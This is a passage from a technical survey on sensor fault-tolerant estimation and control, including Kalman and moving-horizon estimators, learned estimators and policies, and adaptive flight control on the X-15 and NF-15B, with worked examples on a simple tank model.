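Under the standard fault, sensor 1 reads 2 degrees high with nothing to mark it. The gains are 0.917 for sensor 1 and 0.037 for sensor 2, so the prediction keeps a weight of 0.046. In the long run the shift s in the estimate satisfies

s = 0.917 × 2 + 0.046 × 0.9s

which gives s = 1.91. The filter passes on nearly the whole bias, slightly more than the memoryless rule with weights 0.952 and 0.038, which passed on 1.90. Its memory does not help because the earlier estimates contain the same error. With u = −0.9m, the tank's mean squared deviation rises from 0.79 to 3.76.

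The variance P does not change, because the filter calculates it from the model and the noise variances, not from the readings. The filter still gives a standard deviation of 0.19 degrees for an estimate that is wrong by ten times that amount. A policy that used P to judge uncertainty would get no warning of the error.

Many filters add a *gate*, which skips the update when a reading lies too far from the filter's prediction. A gate that rejects 1% of healthy readings would reject the first biased reading from sensor 1 only about 35% of the time. Once the filter has accepted a few biased readings, the gap between reading and prediction averages only 0.28 degrees, and the gate rejects biased readings barely more often than healthy ones.

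### Estimating over a window

*Moving-horizon estimation* looks for the sequence of temperatures that best explains all the readings in a recent window of N steps. For the tank it chooses x(t−N), …, x(t) to minimise

(x(t−N) − m⁻)²/P⁻ + Σ (x(j+1) − 0.9x(j) − u(j))²/0.76 + Σ (y1(j) − x(j))²/0.04 + Σ (y2(j) − x(j))²

The first term summarises the data from before the window. The next sum penalises disturbances, and the last two penalise disagreement with the thermometers. At each step the window moves forward and the computer solves the problem again. If a reading is missing, its term drops out. In this basic form, with m⁻ and P⁻ taken from the Kalman filter, the final temperature in the solution equals the filter's estimate. The extra computation is useful only when the engineer changes the problem in a way the filter can't handle.

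*Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities*, a 2025 simulation study, uses typical estimator settings. The window is 24 steps, or eight hours, and the sensor weights come from the noise levels that a standard benchmark recommends. The simulator used the same noise levels to corrupt the readings, so the estimator had better information about its sensors than a real plant would provide.

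Adding *constraints* to the estimator can help. Suppose the coolant cannot bring the tank more than 3 degrees below its set point. If sensor 1 drops to −8 while the prediction and sensor 2 are both at 0, the Kalman filter's estimate jumps to −7.3. An estimator with the constraint x ≥ −3 stops at −3. The constraint does not correct errors within the possible range, such as the 2-degree bias.

Another change is to replace the squared penalty with a *robust loss*, which grows more slowly for large errors. The simplest version caps the penalty. Suppose the cap is 9, the squared penalty for an error of three standard deviations, and the prediction and sensor 2 are both 0. Fitting a spike of 5 degrees on sensor 1 in a single step would incur a penalty of at least 52, while ignoring it incurs 9, so the estimator ignores it. Fitting a reading 2 degrees too high incurs a penalty of only 8.3, so the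 estimator keeps it.

The capped loss handles a lasting bias no better. If the estimated temperatures follow sensor 1, its readings fit well and sensor 2 appears to read 2 degrees low. This adds a penalty of about 4 per step, whereas rejecting sensor 1 would add 9. The estimator follows the faulty sensor because the weights are set as if it were the more accurate one.

Other robust losses change shape gradually. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Moving Horizon Estimation* (2022) derives one that gives more weight to readings that fit the rest. In *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions*, Deniz, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) choose the shape automatically for each reading in the window. They simulated a tractor pulling a trailer, with occasional position errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Over 1,000 trials with normally distributed noise,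 the mean squared error was 0.165, against 0.196 for their earlier method with one fixed shape, but the calculation took almost four times as long. Trying three preset shapes and keeping the best gave 0.162 in less time. With uniform noise, the adaptive method was the most accurate. They didn't test an estimator with ordinary squared penalties, so the results don't show how much a robust loss improves accuracy.

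### Adding the bias to the state

An engineer who expects a sensor to be biased can have the estimator treat the bias as an unknown. The model for sensor 1 becomes y1 = x + b + v1, and the estimator works out the bias b along with the temperature x. Both the Kalman filter and moving-horizon estimation can do this. If the model allows b to change slowly, typically by 0.1 degrees per step, the estimator keeps adjusting it. The table compares the filter that estimates b with filters that have no bias state. The last two columns show the average error in the estimated temperature.

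| Filter | Error variance, healthy | Sensor 1 reads 2 high | Sensor 2 reads 2 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 0.037 | 1.91 | −0.08 |
| Sensor 2 only | 0.55 | 0 | −1.85 |
| Both sensors, with a bias state for sensor 1 | 0.12 | 1.62 at the first reading, 0.26 at the twentieth, then 0 | −1.95 |

The bias state removes the effect of the standard fault but moderately reduces normal accuracy. The estimator now takes the long-run average from sensor 2 and uses sensor 1 only to follow quick changes, so a bias on sensor 2 does nearly as much damage as one on sensor 1 did before. The method works if the engineer knows which sensor stays calibrated.

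With only one thermometer, the estimator runs into a harder limit. Suppose the tank also receives an unknown constant disturbance d, for instance from inflow that is slightly too warm. Apart from noise, the sensor shows z = x + b, and substituting this into the tank model gives

z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + u(t) + d + 0.1b

The bias b and the disturbance d appear only in the sum d + 0.1b. A sensor that reads 2 degrees high in an undisturbed tank therefore produces the same readings as an accurate sensor in a tank that gains 0.2 degrees per step, whatever the controller does, even though the true temperatures differ by 2 degrees. The true temperature is *unobservable*, meaning that no estimator can recover it from these readings.

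Engineers often add a disturbance state d to the estimator so that the controller can cancel steady disturbances. If the tank has only that one thermometer, an estimator with this state treats the sensor's bias as a disturbance in the inflow. The controller then holds the reading exactly at the set point while the tank stays 2 degrees below it.

Assuming that d is zero would make b observable, but only through the sensor's slow self-check, which takes about 170 steps. Adding a second, healthy thermometer makes it possible to separate b from d, because it measures x directly. In general, the number of unknown constants cannot exceed the number of sensors, so two thermometers can separate one bias from one disturbance, but not two biases and a disturbance.

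### Learning the gain

All these estimators need a model, and the Kalman filter also needs noise variances, which engineers rarely know. A recurrent network trained on examples with known states can replace the whole estimator. Such networks come with few guarantees. *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator* (2025) lists error bounds and convergence as open problems for earlier designs that used one network to predict and another to correct.

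KalmanNet keeps part of the filter. It predicts with the engineer's model as usual, then a recurrent network supplies the gain:

estimate = prediction + learned gain × (reading − predicted reading)

According to *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), the network receives recent changes in the readings and estimates, along with the latest prediction errors. Training minimises the error of the final estimate, so it doesn't require the correct gain. The memory of the network's three gated recurrent units takes the place of P. *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (2025) describes the lack of explicit variances as an advantage when the noise is complicated or changes over time. Later versions replace the recurrent units with attention or graph networks, and *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also learns the prediction model.

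The missing variance matters for fault tolerance because without it the gate described above has nothing to compare a prediction error with, and a policy gets no measure of uncertainty. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) note in *Unscented KalmanNet* that one method for recovering the variance works only if the plant has at least as many measurements as states, which is uncommon. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) learns a variance directly. It stayed close to the optimal filter's accuracy when the measurement noise differed from that in training, but its learned variances did not always match its actual errors.

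Ko and Shafieezadeh keep the variance calculation of the unscented Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear plants that passes a few sample points through the model. One network adjusts the noise variances over time, and another adds a limited correction to the gain. On three simulated systems, errors were 26% to 50% lower than with the unmodified filter. On recordings of 11 drone flights, with each flight tested using a network trained on the others, position error fell by 22% and velocity error by 34%. The method assumes that the equation linking the state to the readings is correct and that measurement errors average zero, and a biased sensor violates both assumptions.

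A gain learned on healthy data does not by itself protect against bias. For the tank, the Kalman gains minimise the error on healthy readings, so a network trained well on those readings would approach the same gains, 0.917 and 0.037, and let about 1.9 degrees of the standard fault into its estimate. It needs faults in its training data to do better.

### Comparisons with missing and corrupted readings

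*Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a learned gain with missing readings. Its baseline is the extended Kalman filter, which handles a nonlinear model by using its slope at the current estimate. A network corrects two of the filter's quantities, the covariance between state and reading and the noise covariance, and the gain is then computed from them with the usual formula.

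Kim and colleagues avoid correcting the gain directly because a badly learned gain can make the estimate worse. In a one-state example with prior variance P⁻ = 1 and measurement noise variance R = 1, the variance after an update with gain k is 1 − 2k + 2k². The best gain, 0.5, reduces the variance to 0.5, but a gain of 1.5 raises it to 2.5. In their filter, the calculated variance can never rise after an update, whatever the network outputs. They also limit the size of each correction relative to how surprising the reading is.

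In one simulation, two radars tracked a vehicle, and their readings arrived together in 25% of the 40 steps. The networks received a flag showing when readings were present. In another, a wheeled vehicle measured its distance and direction to three beacons. At each step after the fifth, there was a 10% chance that all three directions were wrong by the same amount, between 15 and 19 degrees. Each filter then used a gate set to reject 1% of healthy readings. The table gives root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

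| Filter | Missing readings, 700 training runs | Missing readings, 30 training runs | Wrong directions | Faults rejected | Healthy readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network corrects covariances, with the guarantee | 1.70 | 1.87 | 0.210 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Same network without the guarantee | 1.69 | 1.91 | 0.252 | 69% | 6.8% |
| Network corrects the gain directly | 1.77 | 1.91 | 0.280 | 81% | 8.3% |
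| Extended Kalman filter | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.223 | 84% | 3.8% |

With plenty of training data, all three networks beat the filter when readings were missing. With 30 training runs, the best network's advantage shrank to less than 2%, and the worst of its 100 repetitions (1.95) did worse than the filter. Many attempts to train the other two networks failed, and their figures for 30 runs are averages over only the successful attempts (48 and 61 out of 100).

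Kim and colleagues tuned the baseline by adjusting a single factor that scales its predicted variance. They also simulated disturbances that were correlated with the measurement noise, which every filter's equations ignored. The networks could learn to compensate for this, but a single scaling factor hardly could, so part of the gap comes from a modelling error unrelated to missing readings. The arrival rate was 25% in both training and testing, and it is unknown how the networks would handle a lower one.

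The direction faults, by contrast, appeared only in the test data, and they were large and brief, the kind a gate is meant to catch. The best network had 6% less error than the extended Kalman filter, and the other two networks did worse than the filter.

### Learned moving-horizon estimation on four tanks

*Online outlier-resilient data-driven moving horizon estimation for linear discrete-time systems* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the example closest to a process plant, a simulation of four connected water tanks. The method estimates all four water levels from two level sensors, without a model of the system. By Willems' fundamental lemma, if a linear system is recorded while its inputs vary enough, every possible short stretch of its behaviour is a weighted sum of stretches in the record. The estimator searches for weights that reproduce the latest inputs and readings, then applies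 them to the recorded levels to estimate the current ones.

The record must therefore include the true levels, which an engineer might obtain with better temporary instruments or from a laboratory. In the simulation, the record covered 100 steps and contained almost no noise. Yao and colleagues required the estimated levels to be at least zero and capped the penalty on each prediction error. During the test, each step had a 2% chance of a fault that added 15 units to the readings, and the ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared the method with an earlier data-driven estimator that uses ordinary squared penalties, under three settings of the weights.

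| Mean squared error over 50 runs | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty (earlier method) | 0.725 | 0.741 | 0.717 |
| Penalty capped at 1 | 1.114 | 1.201 | 1.126 |
| Penalty capped at 100 | 0.574 | 0.699 | 0.573 |

The higher cap reduced the error by 21%, 6% and 20%. The estimator did worse with the lower cap than with no cap, because ordinary noise often exceeded the cap and the estimator discarded good readings along with bad ones. A cap of 100 corresponds to a combined error of 10 units in the two readings, which is between the largest noise (about 2) and the faults (15). Yao and colleagues knew the size of the faults when they chose this cap, whereas an engineer in a plant would have to guess. Two of the three weight settings for the earlier method came from the paper that introduced it, so they were not chosen to make it look bad. The recorded data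 contained no faults.

This method would mostly fail to reject a bias, because the capped penalty equals the ordinary one for offsets of up to 10 units, or 20 standard deviations of the noise. Yao and colleagues also prove that the estimation error stays bounded however large the faults are, but the proof assumes a limit on the number of faulty readings in each window, and a lasting bias makes all seven readings in their window faulty.

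None of these comparisons of learned estimators includes lasting sensor bias. The closest evidence comes from the virtual-sensor benchmark described earlier, where pretraining on artificial faults helped with bias but no controller was involved. Adding biased runs to an estimator's training data should help when other instruments provide enough information to reveal the fault. It cannot help with only one thermometer, because bias and a real temperature change can produce the same readings, and the network then gives the same estimate for both. Suppose half the training runs have a sensor that reads 2 degrees high, and the other half have an accurate sensor and an inflow that adds 0.2 degrees per step. If the readings are the same, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is halfway between the two possible temperatures, so it is wrong by 1 degree in both cases.

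## Switching control after a fault, tolerating it without switching, and where learned controllers fit

An estimator with a bias state corrects the temperature estimate but leaves the rule that sets the heating unchanged. Engineers can also change the controller itself. Fault-tolerant designs fall into two classes, depending on whether anything changes after a fault. *Fault-tolerant Control Systems* (Jiang, 2005) describes a *passive* design as one fixed controller. The designer lists the possible failures in advance and finds a controller that copes with all of them. An *active* design has a fault detector, a mechanism that decides how to respond, and a controller that this mechanism can alter. *Bibliographical review on reconfigurable fault-tolerant control systems* (Zhang and Jiang, 2008) surveys the literature on active designs, and *Fault-tolerant control systems* (Jiang and Yu, 2012)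 compares the two classes.

### Permanent caution against delay and mistakes

A passive controller needs no detector, so it cannot react late or misidentify the faulty sensor. But a controller that has to stay stable under many failures must be conservative, and Jiang notes that it handles each failure less well as the number it is designed for grows. Its behavior under any other failure is unpredictable. An active design can perform well both before and after a fault, and may cope with unforeseen faults. But it has to decide quickly from a few noisy measurements, and Jiang warns that a wrong decision can be even worse than a late one.

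Suppose the tank's controller applies u = −0.9 times the estimate and sensor 1 develops its 2-degree bias. For as long as the fault lasts, the tank stays about 1.7 degrees too cold with the normal weights and 1.2 degrees too cold with the weights from dropout training. An active scheme might need 16 samples to identify the fault. It then uses sensor 2 alone, with u = −0.5y2. The tank is still 1.7 degrees too cold when the alarm trips, but the average error then falls to 0.7 degrees after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.1 after three.

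The table gives the mean squared deviation, assuming that the detector blames the right sensor.

| Controller | Healthy | First 16 steps of the bias | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weights, no detector | 0.79 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Dropout weights, no detector | 0.87 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Weights trained with random bias (variance 1), no detector | 0.94 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Normal weights, then sensor 2 alone | 0.79 | 3.78 | 1.20 |
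| Bias-trained weights, then sensor 2 alone | 0.94 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

The active scheme with normal weights has a lower total squared deviation over a fault than the bias-trained rule only when the fault lasts more than about 83 steps. A broken thermometer usually stays broken much longer than that, but an intermittent fault may not last that long.

False alarms also make control worse, because each one leaves the tank on its poorer thermometer, sensor 2, until someone has checked sensor 1. Suppose a false alarm comes every 370 steps on average, as it does with a threshold of three standard deviations, and the check takes eight hours at one step per minute. The tank then runs on sensor 2 more than half the time, and its average deviation without any fault is 1.02, which is worse than with the bias-trained rule, which has no alarm. With one false alarm every 15,800 steps, the average would be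 0.80.

A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than the fault. If sensor 2 reads 2 degrees low, the deviation stays at about 0.80 because the sensor has little weight in normal control. A detector that wrongly identified sensor 1 as faulty would switch the tank to sensor 2 alone and raise the deviation to 3.98. This mistake is quite likely with only two thermometers, because the two faults look almost the same.

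The tolerable delay depends on the plant. If the tank's factor were 1.25 instead of 0.9, the tank would be unstable. If the reading then stuck at the set point, the controller would do nothing, and a deviation of 0.1 degrees would grow to 3.6 degrees during 16 steps of detection. Jiang notes that slower plants allow more time, and describes *hybrid* designs in which a passive controller keeps the plant stable while the detector works and an active part then improves performance. The controller in the last row of the table works this way. It halves the temperature error during the delay but increases the deviation whenever the sensors are healthy.

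### Three ways to reconfigure

*Reconfiguration* is the change that an active scheme makes after a fault. One option is to hide the fault from the controller with a virtual sensor. When the detector rejects sensor 1, a Kalman filter that reads only sensor 2 estimates the temperature, and the controller still applies −0.9 times this value. The tank's deviation is 1.20. This option suits a learned policy because the network does not need retraining, although its inputs are now less accurate than those it was trained on.

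Another option is to store a controller for each fault and switch to the one that matches. For the loss of sensor 1, that controller is u = −0.5y2, which also gives 1.20. In this tank the virtual sensor leads to nearly the same rule, because multiplying the filter's gain of 0.546 by 0.9 gives 0.49. Storing controllers becomes laborious in a larger plant, since 12 instruments have 12 single failures and 66 pairs. The stored set also covers only the faults that someone planned for.

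*Redesign* instead calculates a new controller after the fault. Suppose sensor 1 starts reading 2.5 times the true deviation, which makes the tank unstable under u = −0.9y1. If the detector can estimate this factor, the controller can divide its gain by 2.5. The new rule, u = −0.36y1, gives a deviation of 0.77, much better than abandoning the sensor. *Design of Restructurable Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (Zhang and Jiang, 2002) proposes a scheme that designs the controller online from the detector's estimates of the states, the parameters and the plant after the fault. Jiang's overview notes that much redesign research assumes a perfect model of the faulty plant, which engineers seldom have. The calculation also has to finish while the fault is already disturbing the plant.

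Process plants have long used simpler forms of fault tolerance. Instrument signals usually run from 4 to 20 milliamps, so a broken wire, which carries no current, cannot be mistaken for a low reading. Jiang adds that plants commonly install several sensors for critical quantities and use voting to combine their readings.

### Where the learned methods fit

A memoryless policy trained with sensor dropout, injected faults or worst-case errors is a passive controller. Simulated faults replace the designer's list, but like other passive controllers, the policy loses some accuracy in normal operation and offers no assurance about faults outside its training. A policy with memory also has fixed weights, but its hidden state can change how it uses a sensor after a run of odd readings. It adapts without an alarm, so the designer has no threshold to tune, but the operator isn't told that a sensor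 needs repair. A dropout-trained policy becomes part of an active scheme when a detector sets its flags, and one network then in effect replaces all the stored controllers.

### Choosing between a reading and an estimate

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, built an active scheme for heating and cooling out of three neural networks, which they trained separately:

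- The predictor estimates the current indoor temperature from the previous 20 one-minute steps of readings and airflow settings.
- The selector receives the sensor's reading, the prediction and the same history, and picks the temperature it classifies as more accurate. Its training examples paired a true temperature with a false one, or two false ones, and the label marked the closer value.
- The controller chooses the airflow every 15 minutes from the selected temperature, the weather and the forecast. It learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action.

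The tests ran in EnergyPlus, a building simulator, with August weather from Riverside, California. The comfort range was 19 to 24 degrees, and a faulty sensor gave a random reading between 10 and 40 degrees. The table shows the temperature violation rate, averaged over the four zones of the larger building, and the energy cost.

| Faults | Violations, ordinary policy | Violations, three stages | Cost, ordinary policy | Cost, three stages |
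|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.8% | 258 | 259 |
| 10% of readings, one step each | 5.1% | 0.6% | 246 | 259 |
| 40% of readings, one step each | 22% | 0.8% | 221 | 302 |
| 80% of readings, one step each | 48% | 1.2% | 188 | 321 |
| About 40% of readings, in runs of five steps | 29% | 8.8% | 211 | 261 |

The scheme held violations near 1% even when four readings in five were false, though its cost was 24% above normal. It did much worse when faults lasted longer. Faults lasting five steps falsified about as many readings as the 40% case but caused roughly ten times as many violations.

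The longest fault in these tests lasted five minutes. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that sensor bias and drift cause more than 25% of the faults in a common type of air-supply unit, but did not test a lasting bias. After 20 minutes of constant bias, every reading in the predictor's history would be biased, so the prediction would probably shift as well. A 2-degree error is also harder to recognise than a random value from a 30-degree range.

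The predictor needs clean data too. Xu and colleagues suggest collecting it during a new building's first days, when they assume no sensor has failed yet. When they trained the predictor on such data alone, its error was 0.65 degrees with 360 samples and 0.14 degrees with 5,760.

### Small corrections in a steam generator

Li and colleagues call their steam-generator controller active, but by Jiang's definition it is closer to passive, because it has no separate fault detector and they tested the network after its training had ended.

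Li and colleagues introduced each fault after 50 seconds of steady running near 3.14 MPa. One was a bias of −0.1 MPa, another made the sensor read 1.1 times the true pressure, and the third left it stuck at 3.13 MPa. Under a conventional controller without fault tolerance, the pressure settled off target by about the size of the bias, and it diverged when the reading stuck. The learned controller brought the pressure close to the set point in all three cases. They present these results as curves from a simulator.

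The bias result is hard to explain if the policy received only the false reading, because a constant bias cannot be detected from that reading alone. The policy could have succeeded if it had learned in training to treat a steady 3.04 MPa as a sign of a biased sensor, or if the simulator gave it the true pressure. Which of these happened is unclear from the description of the experiment, so the study is weak evidence that the method can recover from an unknown bias.

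### Shutting off surprising sensors

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* combines fault detection with dropout training. It measures surprise as the KL divergence between the world model's distributions over its next internal state with and without the latest observations. When surprise is abnormally high, the method searches for the subset of sensors that produces the least surprise, and the policy acts on that subset. The driving simulator provided seven kinds of input, which have 127 non-empty subsets. A faster search that ranks the sensors did about as well as trying them all.

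The tests corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, jitter or delay, and always left at least one sensor healthy. The agent was not told about the failures. It did best under glare and jitter, where the corrupted images badly misled the other methods. Every method performed somewhat worse when the faulty sensors repeated old images, perhaps because an old image still looks plausible.

A sensor can have low surprise and still be inaccurate. For a healthy sensor, the average surprise measures how much information the reading gives the model. In the tank it is 1.5 for the accurate sensor 1 and 0.3 for sensor 2, in natural-logarithm units. Searching for the least surprise would therefore tend to select the less accurate thermometer even if both were healthy. The method limits this problem by searching only when the surprise is abnormal. It may also miss a lasting bias once the model has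 absorbed the first few false readings, as the gate on a Kalman filter does.

For an agent with a single camera, the method rejects an image if the model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations from normal. The agent then runs on the model's predictions until the method accepts an image again. The agent has no feedback during that time, so a cautious driving policy would pull over.

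### Policies that retrain themselves

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* describes a controller without a detector that changes its own weights while it runs. Each recurrent policy in the group sees a different random subset of the readings. It proposes an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The method combines the proposals one at a time. If the combined action so far is m with variance s, and the next policy proposes μ with variance σ², then

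k = s / (s + σ²)
new m = m + k(μ − m)

Suppose a shifted sensor has degraded one policy, which proposes 1 degree of cooling with variance 1, while another proposes 0.5 degrees of heating with variance 0.25. Then k is 0.8 and the combined action is 0.2 degrees of heating. After each step, every policy learns to move its proposal towards the combined action. The policy with the higher variance gets the larger learning weight, 0.92 compared with 0.62.

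The simulated robot recovered from a shift of 0.1 applied to one leg angle over 100 episodes of continued learning, with three random seeds for each pretrained group. A plant cannot restart after each failure as a simulated robot can. One test ran without restarts, on a different robot, with noise on two readings that grew to a standard deviation of 0.1. Continued learning let that robot travel farther before it collapsed, but did not prevent the collapse. The experiments did not combine several kinds of sensor fault or use a physical robot.

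The method relies on a policy having high variance when its sensor is faulty. In the tank, the policy that reads the biased sensor 1 gets normal-looking input, because feedback keeps that reading near the set point. If each policy's variance reflects the accuracy of its own sensor, the sensor 1 policy receives more than 90% of the weight. The policy that reads the healthy sensor would then learn to copy the error.

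### Stability proofs

Most proofs about fault-tolerant control concern stability, which means that deviations die out or stay bounded. Stability can be simple to check for a fixed linear controller. In the unstable tank, whose factor is 1.25, the rule u = −k1y1 − k2y2 multiplies the deviation by 1.25 − k1 − k2 at each step. If sensor 1 fails and the software replaces its reading with zero, the multiplier becomes 1.25 − k2, which is below 1 only if k2 exceeds 0.25. Likewise, k1 must exceed 0.25 for the tank to stay stable without sensor 2. A controller that cancels the whole deviation but gives sensor 1 its usual 96% share has a k2 of only 0.05, so losing sensor 1 makes it unstable.

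Engineers call stability under such losses *integrity*, and Jiang cites exact conditions for it in linear plants with several sensors and actuators. But a stable system can still be inaccurate. A constant bias leaves the multiplier unchanged, so the original tank is stable even though it is 1.7 degrees too cold. Jiang criticises research on passive control for focusing on stability and neglecting performance.

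A proof for an active scheme also has to cover the switching, because two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when they alternate. Suppose a plant has two deviations, p and q. Controller A makes the next p equal to 2q and the next q zero. Controller B makes the next q equal to 2p and the next p zero. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if an oversensitive detector switches between them at every step, starting with B when p is 1 and q is 0, the deviation doubles each time.

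Some researchers model the failures and the detector's decisions as random processes and determine whether the average squared deviation stays finite. In the unstable tank, if the alarm has the same chance of tripping at each step, its average delay must be less than 2.8 steps, the same limit as for lost readings. Jiang also cites a hybrid design that stays stable whatever the detector decides and performs better when the decisions are correct.

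The evidence for the four learned schemes comes from simulation, but a related design has a partial proof. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) combines a learned controller for a simulated drone with an observer that estimates sensor and actuator faults. The estimation error converges to zero for constant faults without disturbances, and stays bounded for slowly changing faults with bounded disturbances. The proof uses a model linearised around hovering flight and covers only the estimates, so it does not by itself establish that the drone is stable with a neural network in the loop.

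Such a proof is possible for a very simple network. If a memoryless network reads only sensor 1 in the original tank, the loop is stable as long as the slope of the network's output stays within a range strictly between −1.9 and 0.1 at every reading. A bias does not change these slopes, so the tank still settles, although at the wrong temperature. A proof for a recurrent policy would also have to cover the hidden state, and a proof for a policy that keeps learning would have to cover every change in the weights.

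## Adaptive and reconfigurable flight control as a precedent

Stability is hard to prove for a controller that keeps changing itself, but aircraft have flown with such controllers since the late 1950s. Pilots rated them, and engineers recorded what went wrong. Most of these tests involved damaged or jammed control surfaces, the movable parts of the wings and tail. The aircraft usually had working sensors, with several copies of the important ones.

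### The self-adjusting gain of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air. The same tail movement turns an aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all in thin air, so a gain that suits one altitude is wrong at another. Engineers usually measure airspeed and altitude and look up a gain for each condition. One of the three X-15s instead had an adaptive system that found the gain by itself. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes its operation:

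- A *reference model* converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation rate that an ideal aircraft would have. In pitch, the nose's up-and-down movement, this rate covered 63% of a sudden change in command within half a second.
- The system subtracted the measured rate from this ideal rate and multiplied the difference by a large gain to move the tail.
- A gain changer kept raising the gain until the tail began a small, rapid oscillation, the first sign of instability. It lowered the gain when the oscillation grew beyond a set size.

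The gain at which the oscillation starts is the *critical gain*. In the tank under u = −ky1 it is 1.9, because at that gain each deviation is followed by one of the same size and opposite sign. Near its critical gain, the X-15 followed the reference model closely at almost any air density.

NASA used the system on 65 flights. Pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the two fixed-gain X-15s in most phases of flight, but preferred it above the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a ground simulator, the system kept the aircraft acceptable even when engineers changed its aerodynamics enough to make it unflyable without help.

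The gain changer responded to any oscillation in its frequency range, so electrical noise, turbulence and rapid stick movements could all lower the gain just when the pilot needed it. Large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose too high. On two flights the pitch control then used up all the available tail movement, and the pilot briefly lost roll control because the same surfaces control both pitch and roll.

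The system also masked its own faults. Eight electronic components failed during the programme without affecting performance, and only maintenance technicians found them. Each axis had two channels, and when one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Pilots also no longer felt the change in balance that normally confirms that the landing gear has moved. A learned controller that compensates well could mask a failing instrument from plant operators in the same way.

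### The 1967 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 with adaptive flight control broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a NASA review, calls it the only crew loss on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the accident to an experiment in a wingtip pod. One minute after release, the experiment's motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Data sent to the ground became erratic, and warning lights came on for the computer that processed the inertial measurements. Adams then switched several of his flight readings to that computer while the lights were still on, and at high altitude he had no reliable backup.

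The aircraft slowly yawed off its heading and, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. It came out of the spin in a dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

Accounts of the accident's cause differ. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes it to an adaptive controller that was stable but not robust. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original investigation also named vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. Jeb Orr, one of Barshi's colleagues, told NASA (2015) that several faults, each considered harmless by itself,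 combined to cause the accident. The timeline supports Orr's account best, because bad data and unreliable control came first, and the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft began only after the spin.

The warning lights alerted Adams to the fault, but he had no good data source to switch to, and the ground controllers did not act on his report. The controllers also knew that the aircraft's data disagreed with radar, yet they kept telling him that he looked good.

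### A neural network on the F-15

Later programmes replaced the single adjustable gain with a neural network. In December 1998 Boeing and the US Air Force made two flights with one on the X-36, a remotely piloted, 28%-scale tailless aircraft, to test whether it could compensate for damaged or jammed control surfaces. NASA later flew a design of the same family on a highly modified F-15 with a pilot on board. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests of this design with a frozen stabilator. The stabilators are the two halves of the movable horizontal tail, and they supply most of the pitch and roll control.

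The controller worked in four steps:

1. A reference model converts the stick position into the response of an aircraft that handles well.
2. An error compensator compares the measured response with the reference model. It adds corrections based on the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The result is a desired angular acceleration.
3. *Inverse dynamics* calculates the surface movement that should produce this acceleration. The onboard model is acceleration = Ax + Bu, where x is the aircraft's state and u the surface movement, so u = (desired acceleration − Ax)/B.
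4. A neural network adjusts the desired acceleration to make up for whatever the onboard model gets wrong.

Suppose that, on one axis, A = −1 and B = 5, the pitch rate is 4 degrees per second, and the desired acceleration is 10. The inverse dynamics gives u = (10 + 4)/5 = 2.8. If a frozen stabilator halves B to 2.5, the real acceleration is −4 + 2.5 × 2.8 = 3. To get 10, the controller has to request 24, so the network must add 14. Weights of 1 on both the desired acceleration and the pitch rate would produce this correction at any speed.

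The F-15's network was simple. For each axis it multiplied between 6 and 10 inputs by adjustable weights and added them up. The pitch inputs included the error, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and the commands for roll and yaw, so that the network could learn to cancel unwanted coupling. Every 0.0125 seconds each weight W changed by

−G × (e × b + L × |e| × W) × 0.0125

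where e is the error signal from the compensator, b is the input that the weight multiplies, G is the learning rate, and L sets how strongly the weight is pulled back towards zero. Learning stopped when the error was inside a *dead zone*, set at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. Limits on the weights kept the network from taking too much control.

In early 2006, two test pilots flew in formation while software held the left stabilator fixed at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The table gives their ratings for fine tracking, the task of holding position precisely, on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately with the network on.

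| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | not rated | 2 | not rated |
| Fixed at normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| Fixed 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Fixed 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

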